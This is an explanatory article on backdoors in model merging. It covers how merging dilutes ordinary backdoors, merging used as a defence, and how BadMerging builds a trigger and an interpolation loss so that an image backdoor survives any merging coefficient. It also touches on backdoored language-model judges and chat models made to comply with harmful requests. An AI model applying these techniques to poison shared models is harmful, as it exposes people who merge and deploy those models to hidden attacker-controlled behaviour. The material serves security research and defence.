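# Backdoors that survive model merging, and why designs made for image classifiers transfer poorly to language models

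## Model merging, backdoors and how survival is measured

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network, usually without further training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network responds to an input. The networks in a merge are nearly always fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained network, called the base model. Fine-tuning means training a model a little longer on narrower data, such as medical questions or pictures of traffic signs. The fine-tuned models that go into a merge are called contributed models.

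A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. If one of the models being merged has a backdoor, the merged model may or may not inherit it. The first attack designed for merging appeared in 2024 and targeted image classifiers. Attacks on language models followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Why people merge, and whose models they use

People merge models mainly to save storage and computation. Someone who fine-tunes a separate model for every task has to store and run all of them, while training one model on all the tasks together takes a lot of computation and needs all the data at once (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*). Merging needs only the finished weights. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, merged language models on ordinary processors without retraining, and one of the merged models ranked first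 among models with 7 billion weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. A merged model also takes no more computation to run than any one of the models it combines, whereas an ensemble, the older way of pooling models, runs every member and combines the answers (Song and Zheng, 2026, in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*).

A merged model can keep most of the accuracy of the models it combines. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model separately on eight classification tasks. Merging pairs of the resulting models kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Merging can also help on a single task, as *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often gives a better model than the best single version.

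It is harder to benefit from merging miscellaneous downloaded models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four open language models, found twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random subsets with six different algorithms. Only the oldest and simplest algorithm reliably beat the base model, and its average gain over sixteen benchmarks was generally less than 1%. Since the benefit is so small, people probably keep merging whatever models are available because it takes few resources.

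Some developers merge only their own models, so they face little risk from a backdoor planted by an outsider. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a family of small models for phones and laptops, with merging as the last of three stages after pre-training. Hitit and colleagues note that organisations often accumulate dozens of fine-tuned versions of a model, and merging is a way to reuse them.

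Other merges use models from public platforms, mainly Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. Ilharco and colleagues searched it for models compatible with one mid-sized text model and found 427 candidates. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese-language maths model whose makers merged community uploads chosen for their ability in Japanese and mathematics. An upload can end up in a merge without anyone having checked how it was trained. The person merging sees the weights, a description and perhaps some benchmark scores.

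### The arithmetic of a merge

Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights leaves the change that fine-tuning made. Ilharco and colleagues named this difference a task vector. Most merging algorithms are variations on one formula:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i c_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the weights of contributed model $i$, $\Delta_i$ its task vector, and $c_i$ its merging coefficient, the number that multiplies the task vector in the sum. The person merging the models sets the coefficients, either directly or by choosing an algorithm that sets them, and the people who supplied the models have no say in this choice.

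The formula applies to each weight separately, so a single weight can serve as an example. Suppose it is 0.50 in the base model and 0.80, 0.45 and 0.52 in three contributed models, A, B and C. A plain average uses a coefficient of one third for each contributed model.

| Model | Weight after fine-tuning | Change from base | Change × 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.100 |
| B | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.017 |
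| C | 0.52 | +0.02 | +0.007 |

The last column adds up to +0.09, and the merged weight is 0.59. Model A wanted +0.30 and got +0.10. If A's change was part of a backdoor, only a third of it arrived, which is the main reason ordinary backdoors tend to fade. (Real changes are far smaller than these. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of language models usually moves a weight by no more than 0.002. The proportions work the same way.)

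Five algorithms recur in the experiments on backdoors:

- Simple averaging gives every task vector the same coefficient, one divided by the number of models.
- Task arithmetic, from Ilharco and colleagues, adds the task vectors together and multiplies the sum by a single coefficient, which they chose by testing on held-out data.
- TIES, from Yadav and colleagues, sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, picks for every weight the direction with the larger total movement behind it, and averages only the changes that go that way.
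- DARE, from Yu and colleagues, sets a random share $p$ of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to make up for the loss, after which any other algorithm can do the combining.
- DELLA also thins out each task vector before combining, but it favours keeping the larger changes, as *MergePrint* (2024), a paper on tracing the ownership of merged models, describes it.

These choices greatly affect what happens to a single change like A's +0.30, so "the merge divides everything by the number of models" is a poor general rule. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 would reduce the change to +0.09, while a coefficient of 1, which Hitit and colleagues used, would leave it at +0.30. TIES would compare the total upward movement (0.32) with the downward movement (0.05), discard B's change and average the other two to +0.16. But if the trimming step had already zeroed C's small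 change, the average would ignore it, and the final coefficient would multiply the full +0.30. DARE with $p = 0.9$ would erase A's change 90% of the time and raise it to +3.00 the other 10%. The average would still be +0.30, and averages are what count over a whole network.

Why does adding up weights give a working network at all? Networks that separate teams train from scratch generally do not survive it. Their internal units end up in an arbitrary order, and averaging then blends features that have nothing to do with each other. Fine-tuning from a common base model keeps the units in their places. It also keeps the weights close together, and Song and Zheng give a bound that makes the closeness matter. For two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ (an error score, so lower is better), the plain average satisfies

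$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where the constant $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. The closer the two models, the less the average can lose. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, though, because the comparison is with the average of the two losses. If one parent has a skill and the other lacks it, the merged model can end up halfway between them without breaking the bound. The same goes for a backdoor that only one parent has.

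### Triggers and target outputs

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it, such as a small patch of pixels in an image or a rare word in a text. The target output is what the attacker wants the model to produce when the trigger is present. On inputs without the trigger, a well-made backdoored model behaves like any other, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

What counts as a target output depends on how the model answers. Most of the image experiments use CLIP, a model with two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and a text encoder does the same for a class name such as "stop sign". To classify a picture $x$, CLIP scores its embedding against the embedding of every class name $c_1,\dots,c_k$ on offer and takes the class with the highest score:

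$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{i}\ \langle \mathcal{V}(x), \mathcal{T}(c_i)\rangle$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is the image encoder, $\mathcal{T}$ is the text encoder, and the angle brackets stand for the similarity score. CLIP can perform a different task with the same weights if it is given a different list of names. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, explain that people who fine-tune and merge CLIP models normally leave the text encoder untouched, so "stop sign" has the same embedding in every contributed model and merging changes only the image encoder. An attacker whose target output is "stop sign" therefore only needs the trigger to bring the picture's embedding closer, by any margin, to that name's embedding than to any other on the list.

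Language models such as Llama and Qwen have no such list of answers. They write by autoregressive decoding. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It picks one, appends it, and starts again. The probability of a whole text $y$ of $T$ tokens in answer to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

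$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Liquid AI uses a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, while a typical image task in these experiments has about a hundred classes. An attacker who wants a specific text also needs the model to choose the right token at every step. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a small early error can spoil the rest of the text.

### What the attacker knows and controls

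Papers on backdoors set out a threat model, a list of what the attacker can do and know. In the usual one for merging, the attacker has complete control over a single contributed model and nothing else. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states it for language models. The attacker knows the base model, whose weights are normally public, but does not know how many other models will be merged, what tasks they bring, which algorithm the user will choose or what settings the user will give it. This is harder than an ordinary backdoor attack, where the model goes straight into use, because somebody else will scale the model's task vector by an unknown number and add other unknown task vectors to it.

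*BadMerging* (Zhang et al.) describes two ways a backdoored model could enter a merge. In one, the attacker uploads a model with excellent scores to a public platform and waits for people to download it. In the other, several companies pool models trained on private data, and one company contributes a backdoored model. An on-task attack targets the task that the attacker's own model was trained for, while an off-task attack targets a task that another contributor's model was trained for. For example, in an off-task attack, a model fine-tuned on everyday objects could make the merged model misread speed-limit signs as stop signs.

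The threat model perhaps slightly overstates the attacker's ignorance, because merging algorithms come with recommended settings that many users will keep. For task arithmetic, the commonly quoted coefficients are 0.3 and 0.4. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker prepare for a range of common coefficients, which seems fair. The threat model also assumes, in the attacker's favor, that somebody picks the malicious model, so the model must look worth picking. Every success rate in these papers is measured after that choice, and none of them shows how often users would pick the malicious model from the thousands on offer.

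### Measuring survival

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which a model gives the target output. Clean performance is the model's score on inputs without the trigger. To show that a backdoor survived a merge, researchers have to report the ASR before and after merging, and the clean performance of both the contributed and the merged model.

Measuring whether a backdoor survives merging requires the attack success rate (ASR) of the contributed model as well as that of the merged model. If the ASR falls from 100% to zero, the merge removed the backdoor, but if it was zero before merging, there was no working backdoor to remove. A high ASR after merging can also mislead. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues tested a trigger tuned to fool the base model, without planting a backdoor. The contributed model gave the target class on only 0.45% of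 triggered images, but after a TIES merge the rate was 52.27%. No backdoor had survived, because the contributed model never had one. The trigger worked on the merged model because that model was closer to the base model than the contributed model was. This result is still bad for the user, but checking the contributed model for a backdoor would not have prevented it. In the same experiments, a task arithmetic merge with no attack gave the target class on 0.18% of triggered images, which is the level to which a failed attack should fall.

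Clean performance matters because people check models before they use them. Yuan and colleagues assume that the user tests a contributed model on its advertised task before merging. They adapted LoBAM, an attack originally made for image models, to the language model Llama-3-8B. At its stronger setting, the attack had an ASR of 100% before and after merging. But on a yes-or-no task about whether two sentences mean the same, the merged model scored 50.6% on clean inputs, against 77.8% for a merge of clean models. Based on the difference they report, the contributed model scored zero on its advertised task, so a user who tested it would not have merged it.

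A merged model's clean performance should be compared with that of a merge of clean models, because merging itself lowers performance. In the same experiments, merging three clean models with task arithmetic lowered performance by between 1.2 and 5.2 percentage points per task compared with the separate models. Papers also report clean performance in different ways. *Merge Hijacking* lists it task by task. *BadMerging* mostly gives average accuracy over all the merged tasks, and *RogueMerge* divides each task's score by the base model's score and averages the ratios. An average over six tasks can hide a collapse on one of them, so task-by-task figures are the better evidence when a paper claims that its attack doesn't affect clean performance.

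## Ordinary backdoors usually fade when models are merged

BadNets, the classic backdoor attack from 2017, adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to the target class, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. Zhang and colleagues tested how well BadNets and three other older attacks, all designed for a single model, survive merging. Of the other three, LabelConsistent leaves every label correct, which makes the poisoned data harder to spot. TrojanNN and Dynamic Backdoor compute a patch that suits the network instead of using an arbitrary one.

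In the main test, the attacker's model, a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR100 (small pictures in a hundred everyday classes), was merged with five clean models for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The trigger covered 1% of the picture and the target output was a CIFAR100 class, so the attacks were on-task. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, Zhang and colleagues used three merging algorithms that need some data. RegMean chooses weights that keep each layer's outputs close to those of the contributed models. AdaMerging uses unlabelled examples to learn a separate coefficient for every layer of every task vector, and Surgery adds a small correcting module on top of AdaMerging. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

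| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| BadNets | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| LabelConsistent | 89.49 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.36 | 2.41 | 1.62 | 5.53 | 2.35 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.88 | 12.89 | 5.44 | 28.29 | 15.98 |

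BadNets' attack success rate fell from 100% to 4.99% under task arithmetic, and even lower under the other algorithms. Dynamic Backdoor held up best, at 20.88% under task arithmetic and 28.29% under AdaMerging. When the attacker's task was ImageNet100, another set with a hundred classes, Dynamic Backdoor kept 25.07% under task arithmetic but at most 6.75% under the other algorithms. The three Dynamic Backdoor results above 20% contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that all existing attacks fall below that level. A backdoor whose trigger works on about a quarter of images is weak but still present.

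Zhang and colleagues also tried BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor as off-task attacks, aimed at a make of car that only one of the clean models had learned to recognise. Neither attack succeeded more than 2.45% of the time.

### Why a small coefficient switches a backdoor off

A toy example shows the mechanism. Take one picture with the trigger on it, and let its margin be the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The backdoor fires when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin is −4 in the base model, which has never learned anything about the trigger, and the attacker's task vector adds 10 at full weight. If the effect grows in proportion to the merging coefficient $c$, the margin in the merged model is

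$$m(c) = -4 + 10c,$$

and the backdoor fires only when $c$ is above 0.4.

The attacker's own model has a coefficient of 1 and a margin of +6, so the backdoor appears to work perfectly before upload. In a plain average of two models, the coefficient is 0.5 and the margin is +1, so the backdoor still works. In an average of three, the margin drops to about −0.67 and the merged model classifies the picture correctly again. Under task arithmetic with the usual coefficient of 0.3, the margin is −1 however many models are merged, so this backdoor would fail even with two.

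The ASR after a merge usually falls between 0% and 100% because pictures have different margins in the base model. At a coefficient of 0.3 the backdoor adds 3, which is enough to move any picture whose margin was above −3 into the target class. The 4.99% that remains for BadNets could consist of such pictures. Different starting margins could also explain why Dynamic Backdoor does better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its computed patch may push pictures toward the target class even when the attacker's coefficient is zero. In the toy example, this means the margin starts closer to zero than −4.

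Merging also scales down the useful part of each task vector, but ordinary skills probably survive because the base model already has a good deal of them. On the six tasks in this experiment, the base CLIP model averages 59.09% accuracy, and a task arithmetic merge of clean models averages 76.51%. For many pictures, the base model already gives the right class the highest score or one close to it, so a third of the task vector's effect is enough. But it scores a backdoor's target class well below the top on almost every picture.

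Real networks are not linear. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so 30% of a weight change doesn't produce 30% of the change in the score, and the other task vectors move the scores as well. As in the toy example, though, a smaller coefficient generally weakens the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of triggered pictures at different coefficients. At 1, the embeddings formed a tight cluster that the model classified as the target. As the coefficient fell, they drifted apart, back toward where each picture's content would place them. When Zhang and colleagues averaged models fine-tuned for the same task, each extra model shrank the coefficient, and the success rates of the older attacks quickly dropped to zero.

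### Merging as a cure

If merging weakens backdoors by accident, a user could also merge models deliberately to weaken them. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed this in February of that year, before anyone had published a backdoor built for merging. In its method, the user averages the weights of a suspect model with those of other models that have the same architecture and do the same job.

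They worked mainly with text classifiers, whose target output is a label such as "negative" or "not offensive". Most experiments used BERT-Base, a small text model, and some used RoBERTa-Large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were judging film reviews, spotting offensive posts, sorting news by topic and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Arora and colleagues planted backdoors with five attacks:

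- a text version of BadNets, which scatters rare words through the input
- InsertSent, which adds a whole sentence
- Syntactic, which rephrases the input into an unusual sentence structure
- LWS, which swaps words for synonyms
- BITE, which works in words that the training data associates with the target label

The main experiment averaged six models fine-tuned on the same data, one clean and five with a different backdoor each. Over the four tasks, the attack success rate fell from about 95% to about 26%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about a point on average. Much of the remaining 26% wasn't due to backdoors, because a clean classifier also makes mistakes, especially when the trigger changes the wording. The clean model gave the target label on about 20% of the same inputs. For BITE on film reviews, the rate was still 47.5% after merging, but it was 41.4% for the clean model.

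Merging a poisoned model with four other poisoned models weakened its backdoor because each had learned a different trigger. For any given trigger, the other models were effectively clean, and in the merge of all six models the backdoor entered the average with a coefficient of one sixth. On film reviews, the BadNets backdoor fell to 12.7% in that merge and to 17.3% when the clean model was left out. Merging the poisoned model with only the clean one left the backdoor at 59.3%.

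In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues varied the number of clean models, merging the BadNets-backdoored classifier with every combination of clean models trained on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon.

| Clean partners | Coefficient of the backdoored model | ASR after merging |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5% |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8% |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0% |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8% |
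| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3% |
| All three | 1/4 | 13.1% |

These results closely resemble the toy example, with most of the backdoor surviving at a coefficient of one half and little of it at one quarter. However, different partner models gave quite different results at the same coefficient, which the toy example's formula cannot explain because it contains only the coefficient. A user who merges a suspect model with one clean model could end up with an attack success rate of 99.5%.

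The merging method made less difference. On film reviews, the average ASR was 23.1% with simple averaging, 22.8% with TIES and 23.5% with Fisher merging, which gives more influence to the weights that matter more to each model. Varying the share of poisoned training data from 1% to 20% also had little effect on the ASR after merging.

Training length did matter in two-model merges. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean model for only three, the merged model kept an ASR of 67.3%, far more than in the other combinations. In the toy example, longer training would correspond to adding more than 10. An attacker who had never heard of merging could get this benefit by training for longer than usual. Training length had less effect in six-model merges. Arora and colleagues drew 200 of them with random training lengths, and the ASR stayed near that of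 the clean model.

In an appendix, Arora and colleagues test language models that write text. The backdoored models, which they downloaded from a 2023 competition, produced a fixed string on 98.5% of triggered prompts before merging and 2.0% after merging with a clean model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the merged model scored 55.5, between the backdoored model's 50.0 and the clean model's 61.8. Another test used a model poisoned to mention McDonald's. Merging reduced the rate from 3.4% to 0.2%, but the backdoor barely worked even before the merge.

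In their August 2024 conference paper, Arora and colleagues described the protection as a "cost-free bonus" of a technique people were already using. That was a fair description for the attacks they had tested, but they had no theory of how many other models must be merged with a backdoored one to remove a given backdoor.

### What later tests found

None of the merges in *Here's a Free Lunch* contained two models with the same trigger. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried that harder case with judge models, which are language models that grade other language models' answers. One judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the other picked the better of two answers. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned both from Mistral-7B and poisoned 10% of the training data so that an answer containing a certain rare word would get the top score or win the comparison. Then they averaged the two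 judges' weights.

Merging removed the scoring backdoor. When the attacker fully controlled the training data, the poisoned judge gave the top score to 93.8% of triggered answers, and the merged judge gave it to none. The average score fell from 4.9 to 1.62. The comparing backdoor survived much better. The poisoned judge preferred triggered answers 95.0% of the time and the merged judge 58.8%, compared with 22.5% for a judge with no backdoor. The test set had only 80 prompts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise. Tong and colleagues write in their abstract that merging brings the attack success rate to "near 0%", and the 58.8% appears only in an appendix.

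It is unclear why one backdoor vanished and the other didn't, since Tong and colleagues explain the defence only in general terms, as dilution. The two backdoors may have needed changes of different sizes to succeed. An unpoisoned judge never gave these answers a 5, so the scoring backdoor had to shift the judge's output a lot, whereas a small shift can reverse a choice between two answers.

*Lethe* (2025) uses merging as a defence for people who pay an outside company to fine-tune a language model and don't trust the result. The user trains a small clean model with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on about 10% of the original data and merges it with the delivered model. By default, the merge follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. In one test, the models sorted tweets by emotion and the attack used several triggers together. Merging alone cut the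 attack success rate (ASR) from 74.9% to 4.7% on GPT2-XL, from 100% to 12.9% on Llama-2 and from 100% to 1.8% on DeepSeek-R1. The full defence also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, which lowers the ASR a little further.

Backdoors were harder to remove from chat models. One attack, DTBA, makes a model comply with harmful requests and can spread its trigger over several turns of a conversation. On DeepSeek-R1, the full defence reduced its ASR from 75% to 16%. The choice of merging algorithm also mattered, unlike in Arora and colleagues' experiments. On Llama-2, where DTBA had an ASR of 38% without any defence, the ASR after merging ranged from 2.5% to 36.5% depending on the algorithm, and TIES performed worst. Merging therefore still worked against most ordinary attacks in 2025, but a user could not count on any particular merge to remove an unknown backdoor.

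### The attacker who expects a merge

All these results assume an attacker who did not plan for merging. Such an attacker trains a backdoor to work at full weight and has no reason to make it work at 0.3. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to the 2024 defense, arguing that the attacks in *Here's a Free Lunch* failed because they were not designed for merging. BadMerging, the attack they designed for merging, kept an ASR above 90% in most of their merges.

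*Lethe* tests its defence against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts the backdoored weights beforehand to offset the clean model. On GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, the ASR left by the full defence rose from between 1.2% and 3.6% to between 10.6% and 15.3%. *Lethe* presents this as evidence of robustness, and the defence did remove most of the backdoor, but one fairly simple adjustment more than tripled the ASR that remained.

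Other attackers might use the merge itself to activate the backdoor. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *From Purity to Peril*, built models that each seem harmless but become backdoored when merged. Even well-informed detectors found no backdoor in the separate models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on language models in which the backdoor stays dormant in the contributed model until the merge, so a user who merged the model to clean it would activate the backdoor.

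## BadMerging, an image backdoor built to survive merging

Ordinary backdoors fade in a merge because they only work when the backdoored model's coefficient is near 1, and the person merging usually chooses a much smaller one. BadMerging, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in October 2024, is an image backdoor that works at nearly any coefficient from 0 to 1, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which one that person will choose.

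When the merging coefficient is 0, the merged model contains nothing from the attacker's model, so the attacker controls only the trigger. BadMerging therefore starts with a trigger that already makes a clean model misclassify images. The attacker then fine-tunes a model so that the same trigger also works at a coefficient of 1. A trigger that works at both 0 and 1 will probably work at the coefficients in between, for geometric reasons.

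### A path inside the target class

Write the merged weights as a function of the attacker's coefficient $c$:

$$\theta(c) = \theta_{\text{base}} + B + c\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's task vector, and $B$ is the sum of all the other task vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient. As $c$ goes from 0 to 1, the embedding of a picture with the trigger moves from where a merge without the attacker's model would put it to close to where the attacker's own model puts it. If the embedding stays among those that CLIP assigns to the target class the whole way, the backdoor works whatever coefficient the user picks.

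If a picture's embedding moved in a straight line between two points that CLIP assigns to the target class, CLIP would assign every point in between to the target too. CLIP's score for a class is linear in the embedding, so the embeddings that favour the target over any one rival class lie on one side of a flat boundary. The target region is the overlap of these sides across all rivals, and a straight line between two points in that region cannot leave it.

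The real path is only roughly straight. In the plots that Zhang and colleagues made of triggered pictures, the embeddings closely followed an arrow from one end to the other as the coefficient rose, although a flat plot of a space with hundreds of dimensions can hide some bending. The same regularity appears in other fine-tuned networks under the name cross-task linearity: if two models come from the same base model, a mixture of their weights produces approximately the same mixture of their features. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derived a limit on the error. For features $f$, models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and a mixture $\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$,

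$$\big\lVert f(\theta_\alpha) - (1-\alpha) f(\theta_1) - \alpha f(\theta_2) \big\rVert \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how sharply the features can curve between the two models. The allowed error is zero at both ends and largest halfway, where the factor is 1/8, as in Song and Zheng's bound on the loss. It also grows with the square of the distance between the models. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, which keeps the path close to straight. Unfortunately for the user, this is also the property that makes merging work in the first place.

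The toy example of the previous section shows why both ends matter. There, an ordinary backdoor's margin rose from −4 in the base model to +6 at full weight. Suppose that a trigger tuned to fool the base model starts at +2 instead. (All these numbers are made up.)

| | Margin at $c=0$ | Margin at $c=1$ | Margin at $c=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger, backdoored model | −4 | +6 | −1 |
| Tuned trigger, clean model | +2 | −8 | −1 |
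| Tuned trigger, backdoored model | +2 | +6 | +3.2 |

In the middle row, the attacker tunes the trigger but fine-tunes the model normally. This fine-tuning teaches the model to classify by the picture's content, which undoes the trigger's effect. At a coefficient of 0.3, enough of this training carries over into the merged model to make the attack fail. When the attacker tunes the trigger and also trains the model to respond to it, the margin never drops below +2.

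Triggers can also fool clean models that have not been merged. Researchers have known since 2017 that a small patch with carefully chosen pixels can push an image classifier towards one class on almost any picture. Zhang and colleagues call theirs a universal trigger because the same patch has to work on every picture.

### What training on interpolated features adds

With a tuned trigger and an ordinary backdoored model, some triggered pictures still slipped out of the target class at intermediate coefficients. BadMerging therefore also trains the attacker's model on features between the two ends. For a picture $x$ with the trigger $t$ on it, written $x \oplus t$, the interpolated feature is

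$$F = p\,\mathcal{V}_{\text{adv}}(x \oplus t) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{V}_{\text{pre}}(x \oplus t).$$

$\mathcal{V}_{\text{adv}}$ is the image encoder the attacker trains, and $\mathcal{V}_{\text{pre}}$ is the base model's image encoder, which stays fixed. The number $p$ stands in for the unknown merging coefficient and varies at random during training. The interpolation loss is the usual classification loss on $F$, with the target class as the correct label. The attacker also includes the ordinary loss on clean images to keep the model accurate.

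The escaping pictures probably escape because the true path bends or because the trigger doesn't work on them at the $c=0$ end. Zhang and colleagues attribute the escapes to a non-linear boundary around the target class, but that can't be quite right for CLIP, whose boundaries between classes are flat. If both ends of a straight path lie inside the target region, every $F$ between them does too, and training on $F$ would have nothing to correct.

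In both cases, training on $F$ helps by raising the target's lead in the attacker's model beyond what that model alone needs. Suppose that on a picture with the trigger, the target trails its closest rival by 1 in the base model and leads it by 3 in the attacker's model. Ordinary backdoor training would change little, because the loss on this picture is already low. But at $p = 0.2$ the lead in $F$ is $0.2 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.2$, so the interpolation loss is still high, and training continues to raise the lead in the attacker's model until it passes 4. For pictures on which the trigger already works in the base model, the extra lead provides a margin in case the lead doesn't change linearly between the two models or the other contributors' task vectors reduce it.

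The interpolation loss gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the ordinary loss in every comparison Zhang and colleagues made, with almost no difference in clean accuracy. The interpolation loss helped most on ViT-L/14, the largest of their three CLIP models, where it kept the ASR around 90%.

### Why the base model can stand in for the unknown merge

The path starts at $\theta_{\text{base}} + B$, but the attacker doesn't know $B$, so BadMerging uses $\theta_{\text{base}}$ instead, both to tune the trigger and in the formula for $F$.

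The justification is that task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.042, an angle of about 88 degrees. Fine-tuning on satellite images therefore changes the weights in directions that have almost nothing in common with those that matter for everyday objects. Adding the resulting task vector should leave the model's treatment of everyday objects, and the trigger's effect on them, about the same as in the base model.

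Right angles between weight changes don't guarantee this, because a network isn't linear and the trigger's effect could depend on directions other than the attacker's task vector. Zhang and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and test it in two ways. First, they merged only the five clean models and had each merged model classify CIFAR100 images carrying a trigger tuned on the base model. The merged models assigned 96.44% of the images to the target class under task arithmetic and between 95.88% and 98.25% under TIES, RegMean and AdaMerging. Second, they repeated the full attack with an attacker who knew all the other task vectors in advance. This raised the ASR only from 98.14% to 100%, so an attacker gains very little by finding out what else is in the merge.

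The approximation fails when the other models do the same task as the attacker's. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) measured cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.56 between models fine-tuned on the same dataset. For such merges, BadMerging replaces the base model with a clean model of the same task, which attackers can train because the task is their own.

### Results when the attacker targets their own task

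The main experiment used the six-model merge from the previous section, with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task and the same trigger size. Zhang and colleagues tested the full attack and each of its two parts on its own. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned trigger alone | 0.45 | 18.20 | 52.27 | 42.17 | 23.22 | 11.47 |
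| Interpolation loss alone | 100 | 21.76 | 5.24 | 2.90 | 7.85 | 2.39 |
| BadMerging | 100 | 98.14 | 99.26 | 96.71 | 99.48 | 99.15 |

With ImageNet100 as the attacker's task, BadMerging scored at least 99.84% under every algorithm. The backdoor survived even RegMean and AdaMerging, which don't strictly fit the simple picture of a single coefficient moving from 0 to 1 for the whole task vector.

The tuned trigger did better under TIES and RegMean, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to these algorithms leaving the merged model closer to the base model. The interpolation loss alone did best under task arithmetic, at 21.76%, about four times the BadNets result. This fits the idea that the loss makes the backdoor stronger at full weight, so more of it remains after scaling.

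The tuned trigger alone reached 96.44% in merges that contained no CIFAR100 model, the attacker's or any other, but only 18.2% in a merge that included a CIFAR100 model without a backdoor. In the first case, the merged model handled CIFAR100 pictures much as the base model does, including its weakness to the trigger. In the second, the clean CIFAR100 model's task vector removed most of that weakness. The malicious model thus contributes mainly by teaching the merged model CIFAR100 without making it resistant to the trigger.

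If a user leaves out a suspicious model without replacing it with a clean one for the same task, the same patch can still make the merged model misclassify images, because the weakness was already in the base model.

The attack barely affected clean accuracy. Across the six tasks, accuracy averaged 76.51% for a task arithmetic merge of clean models and 76.39% for the merge that included the backdoored model. The largest loss on any single task was 0.45 percentage points, on CIFAR100. A user who compared the two merges on ordinary images would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also tested several existing backdoor defences against the attack and found them largely ineffective.

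The ASR was 100% with two models in the merge, 99.89% with four and 92.52% with eight. Other combinations of six tasks gave 96.28% and 99.48%. Dilution can't explain the fall from two models to eight, because task arithmetic used a coefficient of 0.3 for every task vector, regardless of how many were merged. More likely, each added task vector moves the model slightly further from the base model, and the small effects add up. BadMerging reports no merge of more than eight different tasks, so it is unclear how the attack would do in a merge of twenty.

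One malicious model can also carry many backdoors. With fifteen pairs of triggers and target classes, some on the attacker's task and some on other people's tasks, the average ASR was 96.5% and clean accuracy was 76.34%. The attack also works when the trigger is a change too faint to notice instead of a visible patch. This version reached an ASR of 94.52% under task arithmetic, compared with 13.48% for the best of three older attacks with invisible triggers.

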